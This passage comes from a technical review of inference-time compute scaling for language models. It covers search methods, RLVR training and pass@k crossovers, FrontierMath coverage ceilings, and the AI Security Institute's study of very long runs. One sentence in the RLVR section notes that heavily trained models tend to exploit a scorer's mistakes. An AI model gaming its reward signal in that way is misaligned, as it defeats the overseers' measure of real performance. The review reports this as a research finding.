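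The scorer can also change how much compute a search uses. With the same model and nominal budget, search guided by one RLHFlow scorer generated nearly twice as many tokens as search guided by the other. That scorer was trained on longer solutions, averaging 333 tokens compared with 237, which may have biased it toward long steps.

Liu and colleagues used fixed thresholds for difficulty: easy problems have p above 50%, medium ones 10% to 50%, and hard ones below 10%. The best methods were:

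| Model size | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7B | Best-of-N | Beam search | Beam search |
| 7B to 32B | DVTS | DVTS | Beam search |
| 72B | Best-of-N | Best-of-N | Best-of-N |

They think large models reason well enough not to need a scorer's help at every step. The total gain was also smaller for larger models. The best strategy raised Llama-3.2-1B from 26.0% to 66.2% on MATH-500, but Qwen2.5-72B only from 83.8% to 91.8%.

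With a budget of 512, the 1B model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, against 71.4% for a single answer from Llama-3.1-405B. On the 2024 AIME, however, it solved 3 of the 30 problems, while the 405B model solved 7. The 1B model had solved 5 with a smaller budget, so the larger budget did not help on AIME. A 3B model beat the 405B model on both benchmarks, scoring 75.6% on MATH-500 and solving 9 AIME problems.

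The small models were paired with scorers that were sometimes much larger. Qwen2.5-7B reached 91.0% on MATH-500 with a 72B scorer and 88.0% with a 7B one. The paper reports that this model with search outperforms rStar-Math, but the comparison uses rStar-Math's single-attempt scores. With its own 64-trajectory search, rStar-Math scores 53.3% on AIME, compared with 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B with search.

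Simple methods look even better in a broader comparison by Liu, Chao and colleagues (2025), *Bag of Tricks for Inference-time Computation of LLM Reasoning*. They ran six methods on eight tasks, including coding, logic and fact-checking, under what they call a fixed token budget. On most tasks, either voting or best-of-N beat both beam search and MCTS. On MATH with Qwen-2.5-7B, voting scored 70.2%, best-of-N 61.2%, beam search 49.2% and MCTS 26.2%.

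The budgets were unequal, since voting averaged 1,878 tokens on those problems and beam search only 836. MCTS used 1,805, nearly as many as voting, so a smaller budget doesn't explain why it did worse. But fewer than 2,000 tokens may be too few for a tree search to learn which branches are good. These results are decent evidence against tree search at very small budgets, but little evidence about how it performs at large ones.

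### The time cost of MCTS

Two methods can use the same number of tokens but take very different amounts of time. Independent samples can all run at once, but MCTS rollouts have to run one after another because each depends on the scores from earlier ones. According to *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (2026), MCTS is also a poor fit for current hardware, because its rollouts proceed unevenly and the chips are most efficient when they process large batches in step.

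Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling*, combined several remedies. To run rollouts in parallel, their system has to stop them all from choosing the same branch before any scores come back. It therefore counts unfinished rollouts as visits and picks the step a from position s with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(N(s) + O(s)) / (1 + N(s, a) + O(s, a))

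Q and N are the average score and the visit count, as in UCT. P is a prior weight for the step, and O counts visits still in progress. If a step has three completed visits and five in progress, including O raises the divisor from 4 to 9, which makes the search more likely to choose other steps.

The system also stops a search early when a solution scores above a threshold or when no open branch can still reach that threshold. A solution's score is the product of its step scores, none of which exceeds 1, so a branch that falls below the threshold can never rise back above it. The second condition was met in only about 5% of searches on MATH-500, so Kim and colleagues relaxed it to ignore branches with a poor first step. The system then gives the freed capacity to other searches, especially those close to the threshold.

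At best, these changes cut the 99th-percentile response time, which only the slowest 1% of requests exceed, by a factor of 2.83 compared with ordinary MCTS. Most of the average improvement came from stopping once a good solution was found, a technique from earlier work. Stopping early alone cut the 99th-percentile time by a factor of 1.38, and also giving up on hopeless searches raised the factor to 1.49. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by less than one percentage point. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, accuracy with Qwen2.5-14B fell from 72.5% to 65.0%, a difference of three problems that could be due to chance.

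Kim and colleagues also found that MCTS with 12 rollouts used fewer tokens than beam search with 8 beams and was slightly more accurate. MCTS did poorly in Wu and colleagues' tests, but they compared it with independent sampling and REBASE, and their version left many solutions incomplete. Kim and colleagues' comparison with beam search doesn't show that MCTS uses fewer tokens than independent sampling.

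### Benchmarks that mix easy and hard problems

In Snell and colleagues' tests, beam search and best-of-N had similar average accuracy even though they behaved very differently on easy and hard problems. An average can therefore look flat while accuracy is changing a good deal underneath. Suppose a larger search budget costs 4 points on easy problems, adds 6 on medium ones and does nothing for the hardest. The effect on a benchmark then depends on its mix:

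| Benchmark | Easy | Medium | Hardest | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0 points |
| B | 20% | 60% | 20% | +2.8 points |
| C | 0% | 10% | 90% | +0.6 points |

Accuracy seems to have plateaued on both A and C, but for different reasons. On A, using best-of-N for the easy problems would avoid the losses and raise accuracy by 2.4 points. Changing the search method would help little on C, where the developer probably needs a better model or far more compute.

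The mix of easy and hard problems also changes with the model. Qwen2.5-72B solves 76% of MATH-500 problems in more than four out of five attempts, so a benchmark that resembles B for a small model can resemble A for a large one. This could partly explain why rStar-Math's two trends varied with the base model, though Guan and colleagues did not report accuracy by difficulty. Separate curves for each difficulty level would help settle such questions if the levels had fixed boundaries, as in Liu and colleagues' study. Sorting problems into fifths always puts a fifth of them in the hardest group, even if the model solves most of that group.

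## Repeated attempts with reasoning models

In best-of-N, beam search and MCTS, a program outside the model selects which attempts to extend and which to drop. A reasoning model does some of this selection within a single attempt by writing out an approach, checking it, and sometimes switching to another before answering. Each attempt therefore uses more tokens but has a higher success probability p, which changes how much repeated attempts can improve accuracy.

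### How training makes attempts longer

Developers train such models with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which needs only problems whose answers a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how this worked for a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model writes 16 answers to each question. A program rewards each answer that matches the key or passes the tests, and also rewards the required format. The training algorithm, GRPO, then compares each reward r_i with the others in its group:

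A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive A and lowers the probability of those with a negative A. Leaving the format reward aside, if 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an A of 1.73 and each wrong one has an A of −0.58. If only one is right, its A is 3.87. If all 16 are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. For a problem with p = 0.005, all 16 are wrong 92% of the time.

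The reward does not depend on an answer's length or method, yet the answers grew steadily longer during training. The model increasingly revisited its earlier steps and tried alternatives. Its average single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and voting among 16 answers reached 86.7%. DeepSeek avoided learned scoring models here because a model under heavy training tends to exploit a scorer's mistakes, much as best-of-N does when N is large.

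### Five attempts at eight kinds of task

Most evidence on reasoning models comes from mathematics, but *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) tested a wider range of tasks. It compared nine leading models of early 2025, four conventional and five reasoning, all since surpassed. Besides mathematics and science questions, the tasks included scheduling meetings, answering questions about mazes and maps described in text, and solving two classic search problems. These were 3SAT, which involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, and the travelling salesman problem (TSP), which involves finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

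The team usually ran each model five times per problem. The table shows results for a conventional model (GPT-4o) and a reasoning model (o1). For each, it gives the average accuracy of one attempt and the coverage of five, which the paper calls "best-of-5".

| Task | GPT-4o, average | GPT-4o, best of 5 | o1, average | o1, best of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 7.3% | 13.3% | 73.3% | 96.7% |
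| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | 26.9% | 40.1% | 67.5% | 81.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 48.1% | 74.2% | 76.7% | 90.4% |
| Calendar planning | 27.9% | 59.2% | 86.1% | 92.5% |
| 3SAT | 13.0% | 35.1% | 88.9% | 98.4% |
| TSP | 10.2% | 19.6% | 45.8% | 63.9% |
| Maze | 45.1% | 68.3% | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| Spatial map | 66.4% | 78.2% | 83.8% | 89.1% |

Every model gained from repeated attempts on every task, so training a model to reason at length does not remove that benefit. But the size of the gain varied a lot. o3-mini had the highest average of all nine models on 3SAT, at 96.1%, but it averaged only 62.0% on calendar planning, and five attempts raised that only to 67.0%. It often broke simple constraints, such as the length of the meeting, and a model that makes the same mistake on every attempt gains little from more attempts.

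Coverage is a realistic target on the tasks where a program can pick out a correct answer from several attempts, which excludes GPQA. A program can directly check a proposed 3SAT solution or meeting time. Proving that a TSP route is the shortest possible is hard, but a program can add up the lengths of five proposed routes and choose the shortest, which will be optimal if any of the five is.

GPQA also makes conventional models look closer to reasoning models than they are. Balachandran and colleagues found that the lowest best-of-5 score of any model and the highest average score differed by 70 points on 3SAT but only 3.5 on GPQA. They took the small difference on GPQA as a sign that a conventional model trained to pick its best answer could nearly match the best reasoning model. But GPQA questions have four options, so five random guesses would include the right one 76% of the time, slightly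 more often than GPT-4o's five attempts did.

### Up to 256 calls, and feedback between calls

The same team gave GPT-4o up to 256 independent calls per problem on AIME 2025 and on two sets of 100 TSP problems. On the easy TSP set, coverage rose from 42% to 95%, close to o1's, but it barely improved on the hard set. The number of possible routes probably explains much of this difference. The smallest problems in the benchmark have six cities and only 60 different round trips, so 256 random trips would have a 99% chance of including the shortest one. The largest problems have 13 cities and about 240 million round trips.

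On AIME, GPT-4o's coverage grew linearly with the logarithm of the number of calls. Some of that growth may be luck, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and 256 random guesses would include the correct one 23% of the time.

In a sequential version, the model received feedback after each wrong answer and tried again, with up to 32 calls for GPT-4o. The feedback came from a second copy of the same model, which could see the correct answer but was not allowed to reveal it. For GPT-4o, sequential calls were more efficient than independent ones on easy TSP problems but less efficient on AIME, probably because GPT-4o is worse at spotting flaws in a mathematical argument than in a short route. o1 gained more from feedback than from independent calls. These results overstate how well revision would work in practice, where no critic knows the answer or can be certain that an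 attempt was wrong.

### Where extra tokens did not help

Longer reasoning was not reliably more accurate. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1 used at least five times as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored slightly lower. On GPQA, o3-mini used about 11,100 tokens per chemistry question and got 66% right, but used 3,300 per physics question and got 92% right. On TSP, the number of tokens stopped growing at about the sixth of eight difficulty levels, while accuracy kept falling. In calendar planning, by contrast, the models generated more tokens as the constraints tightened, and their accuracy declined less.

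Models write more when a problem is harder for them, so comparing chemistry with physics can't show that long answers cause errors. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Think Deep, Think Fast*, controlled for difficulty by comparing several answers to the same question. Reasoning models' correct answers were still typically shorter than their wrong ones. But cutting the reasoning off early and making the model answer reduced accuracy considerably, so long answers seem to be more a sign of errors than their cause.

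### Can many samples replace a reasoning model?

Wang and colleagues also found that conventional models did not catch up with reasoning models when given many attempts and no external verifier. Llama-3.3-70B stayed well behind a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, even with a very large budget. The conventional model was the better choice only when the budget was too small for a long chain of thought.

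The result fits the limits on voting, since adding votes cannot change a model's most common answer the way training can. The comparison does not rule out that conventional models could catch up in coverage on tasks with an exact checker, as GPT-4o did on easy TSP problems.

For the reasoning models, almost no method beat a plain majority vote, and voting itself added little. The alternatives included best-of-N, repeated revision and mixture of agents, in which several models propose answers and another combines them. In best-of-N, the model had to score its own answers, so these results are weak evidence of how trained or exact verifiers would perform. Llama-3.3-70B was an exception: revision beat voting on every task the team compared. But the team ran the compute-heavy revision methods only once, and revision did not have the same advantage with Qwen2.5-72B.

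### Does the training widen what a model can solve?

A reasoning model could score higher because it solves new kinds of problem, or because it has a higher p on problems that the original model already solved occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the second explanation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter original model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

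A two-problem benchmark shows how the curves can cross. Suppose training raises p from 0.3 to 0.8 on one problem and lowers it from 0.01 to 0 on the other. Average accuracy rises from 15.5% to 40%. But the original model has higher coverage from eight attempts onwards, and at 256 attempts it reaches 96%, compared with 50% for the trained model.

Yue and colleagues saw this trade-off during training. In one experiment, average accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved, and it also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, instead raised coverage at every k, probably because those solutions can contain methods that the smaller model would almost never produce, while RLVR trains the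 model only on its own attempts.

One reply is that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, and argues that RLVR does promote correct reasoning. Luck is a concern on AIME, but it probably doesn't explain the whole crossover. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the GSM8K problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time, and found a sound solution to 24 of the starting model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. The curves also crossed on coding problems, where it is nearly impossible to guess a program that passes every test.

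Another reply is that the training was too short and too narrow. ProRL, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, argued that longer training on more varied problems does extend what a model can solve.

### A statistical test of the crossover

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tested whether these crossings could be due to chance. The test required clear evidence that the trained model was ahead at some k and behind at a larger one. Of nine public models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per attempt, only one passed, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for running many tests. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models. The tests often had little power, so the crossings may still be real. For ProRL, Yang estimated only a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the size the data suggested.

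Token limits also distorted the comparison. On one set of 1,000 problems, the model DeepScaleR never fell behind its starting model with a limit of 8,000 tokens, seemed to fall behind at 16,000, and clearly did at 32,000. At 8,000, 31% of the starting model's attempts ran out of tokens, compared with 12% of DeepScaleR's, so the starting model solved fewer problems than it could have with a higher limit.

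Yang then ran a cleaner comparison, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens and 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data. The table shows each trained model's lead over its starting model, in percentage points:

| Trained model | 1 attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 |
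| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 |

The crossings for the two smaller models passed the test, and neither 7B model showed a clear loss. ProRL's crossing counts against the claim that longer training avoids the problem, at least on competition mathematics. But all the losses are small compared with the gains at one attempt.

The losses came from a few problems. DeepScaleR and ProRL each failed all 128 attempts on 33 problems that their starting model had solved at least once. Some of these failures may be bad luck, because a problem with a 1/128 chance of being solved on each attempt goes unsolved in 128 new attempts 37% of the time, even if training changes nothing. Bad luck clearly doesn't explain all of them. In an earlier run, ProRL had 22 such problems, and 13 of them remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts. On lost problems, the trained model tended to give the same wrong answer repeatedly,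 often one that the starting model also gave often.

Training could help one problem and hurt another of equal difficulty. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one 105 times and never solved the other. Yang found that training raised p on hard problems on average, which contradicts the idea that it improves easy problems at the expense of all the hard ones.

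Yang also trained several versions of one 1.5B model and compared them on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. All four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the original model after roughly 200 attempts, and at 4,096 they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems. A version trained on written solutions stayed ahead of the original throughout and solved 24 more problems at 4,096 attempts. This reversal was statistically clear for only one GRPO version, but the pattern agrees with Yue and colleagues' contrast between RLVR and distillation.

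So RLVR mostly raises p on problems the starting model could already solve occasionally, though it can sharply lower p on a few of them. Whether it also adds abilities depends on how small the starting model's p must be before a problem counts as unsolvable for that model. The direct evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it may not apply to the largest models and longest training runs.

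### Keeping solutions varied during training

Since the losses come from a narrowing range of answers, much work in 2026 has tried to keep that range wide. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies the training objective as one cause of the narrowing. A model that uses each of two valid methods 40% of the time earns the same average reward as one that uses a single method 80% of the time. The usual objective therefore does not favor keeping both methods, and the paper proposes one that does. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) concludes that, with ordinary numbers of rollouts, most training updates come too late to improve coverage at large k.

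*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes three kinds of earlier remedies. The first penalises the model for becoming too certain of its next token, the second rewards pass@k directly, and the third changes the training data or alternates RLVR with training on written solutions.

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), by Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues at Meta, examines how much each attempt should count in training. It shows that a simple form of GRPO gives a problem a total weight proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on that problem. A problem with p = 0.5 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.01. Shifting weight towards hard problems makes each update more informative but noisier. Giving successes more weight quickly narrows the model's output, because correct solutions resemble one another. Giving failures more weight speeds up early learning but eventually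 reduces pass@100 as well.

Their method, FADE, adjusts these weights during training. It gave the best balance of accuracy and diversity in their tests on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and AIME, with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. They also found that the randomness of a model's output did not predict its pass@100. Yue and colleagues had similarly found that raising a trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the starting model's recovered only a little of the lost coverage, so random wording evidently does little to make up for a lack of different solutions.

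### Repeated runs on FrontierMath

In October 2025, Greg Burnham used repeated runs to estimate how much of a very hard benchmark was within reach of the models of the time. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) covers the 290 private problems in FrontierMath's first three tiers, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. Their answers are mostly large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses hardly matter. Burnham ran GPT-5 32 times and also analysed 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web. Gains are in percentage points per doubling:

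| Runs | GPT-5 coverage | Gain | ChatGPT Agent coverage | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | – | 27% | – |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | – | – |

Each gain was about a point smaller than the one before. If that continued, GPT-5 would gain another 0.5 points and then stop, and ChatGPT Agent would gain 3, 2 and then 1. All the runs Epoch had collected from various models had together solved 165 problems, or 57%. Burnham added about 7 points for further runs of these two systems, assuming they would solve different problems, and another 6 for all the other models. That gave a ceiling of 70%. He allowed for errors in up to 10% of the problems, which left about 20% out of reach.

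The forecast depends heavily on how the gains shrink. ChatGPT Agent's last gain was five-sixths of the one before it. If gains kept shrinking at that rate, the remaining ones would total 20 points instead of 6. Sixteen runs are too few to tell which pattern is right. Burnham acknowledged that coverage might keep growing very slowly. As a check, he ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them. But ten is a small sample. If a fifth of the unsolved problems were solvable with that many attempts, a random ten would include none of them 11% of the time.

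The allowance for errors was much too small. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that a revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch corrected 123 problems in the first three tiers and removed five, according to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The share with errors is close to the 43% that no model had solved by October 2025, so wrong answer keys may explain much of the apparent ceiling. It is unclear how many of the unsolved problems had errors, but Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections.

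Newer models had begun to exceed the estimated limits even before the corrections. Figures in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* imply that GPT-5.4 Pro solved about 50% of the problems in the first three tiers, more than GPT-5 had solved in 32 runs. On Tier 4, which consists of research-level problems and was not part of Burnham's analysis, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%. The standard GPT-5.4 needed ten runs to solve the same share.

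GPT-6 Astra then solved 98% of Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, which may explain much of the rise but can't explain all of it. GPT-5.4 missed about 30 of the 48 problems in all ten runs, so at least 11 of the problems it missed were neither corrected nor removed, and GPT-6 Astra must have solved nearly all of those. A coverage plateau shows roughly what one model can do with more attempts, but it is a poor predictor of what later models will do.

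Epoch has since turned to unsolved problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026, and required a proof or disproof in Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%).

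## Seven benchmarks at large token budgets: the AI Security Institute study

The $300 per problem in FrontierMath Erdős can pay for many short attempts or one long one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied very long single attempts in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with limits of 5 to 100 million tokens per run. Accuracy was still rising at the limit on some benchmarks, but on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, it had levelled off by 16,000 tokens.

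The horizontal axis of the institute's curves shows tokens spent within one run, whereas in *Large Language Monkeys* it shows the number of attempts. The institute made five runs per task in each condition and averaged the results, so a rising curve means a longer run is more likely to succeed.

### How the runs worked

| Benchmark | Task | Number of tasks | Token limit per run |
|---|---|---|---|
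| TerminalBench | Work in a command-line terminal | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 12 | 10 million |
| HealthBench (hard part) | Replies to medical conversations | 100 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Expert questions from many fields | 100 | 5 million |
| Cyber CTFs | Short cybersecurity challenges | 71 | 50 million |
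| The Last Ones | One long cybersecurity exercise in 32 steps | 1 | 100 million |

AISI tested three Claude Opus models from Anthropic and three GPT-5 models from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on the first five benchmarks. Each model had ten runs per task, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs. AISI had already collected the cybersecurity results using a very similar set-up, with ten models on the CTFs and five on The Last Ones.

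Two techniques let the runs continue for so long. The first, context compaction, replaced the earlier turns of a conversation with a summary written by the model when the conversation passed 130,000 tokens. The second let a model submit up to 999 answers in one run. After each submission, it received a prompt to refine the answer or try a substantially different approach. Another model ended the run if at least three answers in a row were equivalent, to stop it from looping.

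In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, the software only confirmed that it had saved each answer. In the other half, it reported whether each answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and ended the run at the first fully correct answer. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from HLE because a model with unlimited submissions could try every option.

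The score of run i after t tokens is

S_i(t) = s_i if t ≥ κ_i, and 0 otherwise

Here s_i is 1 if the run ever produces a right answer and 0 otherwise, and κ_i is the number of tokens the run has used when it produces its first right answer. On HealthBench, s_i is the highest score of any submission. The published curves are averages of S_i(t). They cannot fall, because a later wrong answer doesn't cancel an earlier right one.

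This makes the score a kind of coverage within a single run, and it can exceed selection accuracy when models get no feedback. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission of the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often reached a correct answer and then moved away from it. On SWE-Bench Pro, models tended to keep a correct answer once they had one.

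The token counts include both the text the model reads and the text it writes. An agent rereads the conversation on every turn, so the count climbs quickly. On SWE-Bench Pro, 250 turns use about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn, and most of those are presumably reread text.

### Gains beyond the usual budget

McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at each cap with those at the largest budget that published evaluations typically allow (the "usual budget"). The last column below shows the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, which is the mean gain divided by log₁₀(cap / usual budget).

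| Benchmark | Usual budget | Cap | Mean gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

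The two largest gains have spreads almost as large as the gains themselves, so some models improved a lot and others hardly at all. The FrontierMath result is the least reliable because it rests on only 12 problems. Each is worth 8.3 points, so the mean gain is less than one and a half problems. The problems also come from the benchmark's public set, which newer models may have seen in training. Still, Epoch estimated a FrontierMath ceiling using the usual budget of a million tokens, so that ceiling may partly reflect the length of the runs.

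TerminalBench's gain in the fourth column is small because its budget grew by only 37%, and the fifth column does not suggest that the benchmark is nearly saturated. The usual budget of 7.3 million tokens is generous because it corresponds to the longest time limit in public evaluations. Those limits range from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task, with a median of 15 minutes, and the shortest corresponds to about 0.9 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench gained little by either measure.

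The starting budget also explains an apparent conflict with AISI's July 2026 summary, *More compute, more capability*, which reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The June comparison starts at 7.3 and 16 million tokens, after most of that improvement has happened. It is unclear whether the 25% is in percentage points or relative to the score at 1 million tokens, but either is compatible with the small gains above.

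### Which curves were still rising

To decide whether a curve had reached a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues measured its slope over the last doubling of tokens before the cap:

g = ( y(cap) − y(cap/2) ) / log₁₀ 2

Here y is the score in percentage points, so g is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in tokens. The researchers called growth weak if g was below 1, which means a gain of less than 0.3 points in the second half of the budget. This threshold is so low that one or two late successes can exceed it. It takes two in either group on TerminalBench, where each model had 430 runs with feedback and 430 without, and one on FrontierMath, where each group had 60 runs.

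All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten on the CTFs at 50 million. On The Last Ones, three of the five were still improving at 100 million. The exceptions were the oldest model, which made little progress on the exercise, and the newest, which had already completed most of the steps.

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off before the cap, and most of the later ones did not. HLE curves flattened late, with five of the six models reaching a plateau between 64,000 and 5 million tokens without feedback, and four with feedback. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern by model age or developer, as might be expected when two late successes can change a model's classification. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

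McFadyen and colleagues stress that a flat curve may come from the test protocol, so it doesn't prove that more compute is useless. Turn limits, timeouts and poor handling of long conversations can all stop a model from using its budget. The researchers avoided some of these limits, but they tested only one simple type of agent software, and better software might make more of the curves rise.

The rule against repeated answers is another possible cause, because it may end runs that would have succeeded later. It ended about 99% of unsuccessful runs with feedback on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, 92% on HLE, 86% on FrontierMath and 61% on TerminalBench. The rest ran out of tokens. TerminalBench, where the token budget stopped the largest share of these runs, was also the only one of the five benchmarks on which every model was still improving. A model that gives the same answer three times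 probably has no other answers to try, so removing the rule might not raise accuracy much. But the 5 or 30 million tokens on the chart are often a limit that most unsuccessful runs did not reach.

The cybersecurity results show steady growth most clearly. In March 2026, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, reported that success rates rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the token budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60.

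Irregular proposes choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost starts high, because short runs rarely succeed, and falls as the budget grows. It eventually rises again, once most of the extra spending goes to runs that have already made a fatal mistake. The budget with the lowest cost per success can be well below the budget needed to find out everything the model can solve.

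### Answering again, with and without feedback

The next table shows how much the score rose from the first submission to the highest level reached with further submissions, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Average | Submissions for 90% of the gain (without / with) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 17.3 | 12 / 13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 14.4 | 4 / 3 |
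| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 14.2 | 3 / 3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 10.4 | 14 / 5 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 3 / 3 |

Feedback made a statistically clear difference to eventual success only on HLE and SWE-Bench Pro. On HLE, models solved about 24% of the questions with their first answer. Further answers raised this to about 33% without feedback and 50% with it. A model told that its answer is wrong keeps searching, while one without feedback tends to settle on an answer and repeat it. On both benchmarks, successful runs took slightly more submissions with feedback than without it, which suggests that feedback helps more by keeping the search going than by speeding it up.

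Most of HLE's growth with tokens therefore seems to come from repeated attempts at the same question. The models had no tools on HLE and could use at most 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, so a run could hardly spend millions of tokens on a single answer. The curve resembles repeated sampling more than one would expect from a plot against tokens, except that each new answer can take account of the earlier ones. Some of the gain with feedback may also come from elimination, since a question with only a few plausible answers becomes easier each time the software rejects one.

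HealthBench scores rose 14 points with repeated answers but barely rose with tokens beyond the usual budget. These results are compatible if the useful submissions come very early. Three answers give 90% of the gain, and HealthBench answers are short enough that three probably fit within 16,000 tokens. The two results also use different scales, since the token curves use the continuous score, while the submission analysis counts any score above the median of 0.38 as a success.

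The results with feedback apply most directly to tasks with an automatic checker, which most HLE questions lack.

### One deep run or ten shorter ones

McFadyen and colleagues also reanalysed their runs to compare serial and parallel scaling at the same total budget. They split a budget of B tokens into k runs of B/k tokens each and counted a task as solved if any of the k runs solved it. The last column gives the total budget at which ten short runs overtake one long one.

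| Benchmark | Total budget | One run | Ten runs | Ten runs lead from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

On HealthBench and HLE, each answer takes few tokens, so a fresh attempt helps even at small budgets. On the other three benchmarks, the agent has to explore files, run programs or work through calculations before it can answer. If a small budget is split ten ways, each attempt runs out of tokens before the agent can answer, so one long run does better. Splitting the budget starts to help only when each part is large enough for a complete attempt, which on SWE-Bench Pro means 2 to 3 million tokens.

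The comparison favours parallel runs in two ways. First, it measures coverage, not selection accuracy. Second, it gives both sides the same token allowance, but parallel runs may use more of it, because most unsuccessful HLE runs stopped well before the limit and ten runs get ten fresh starts.

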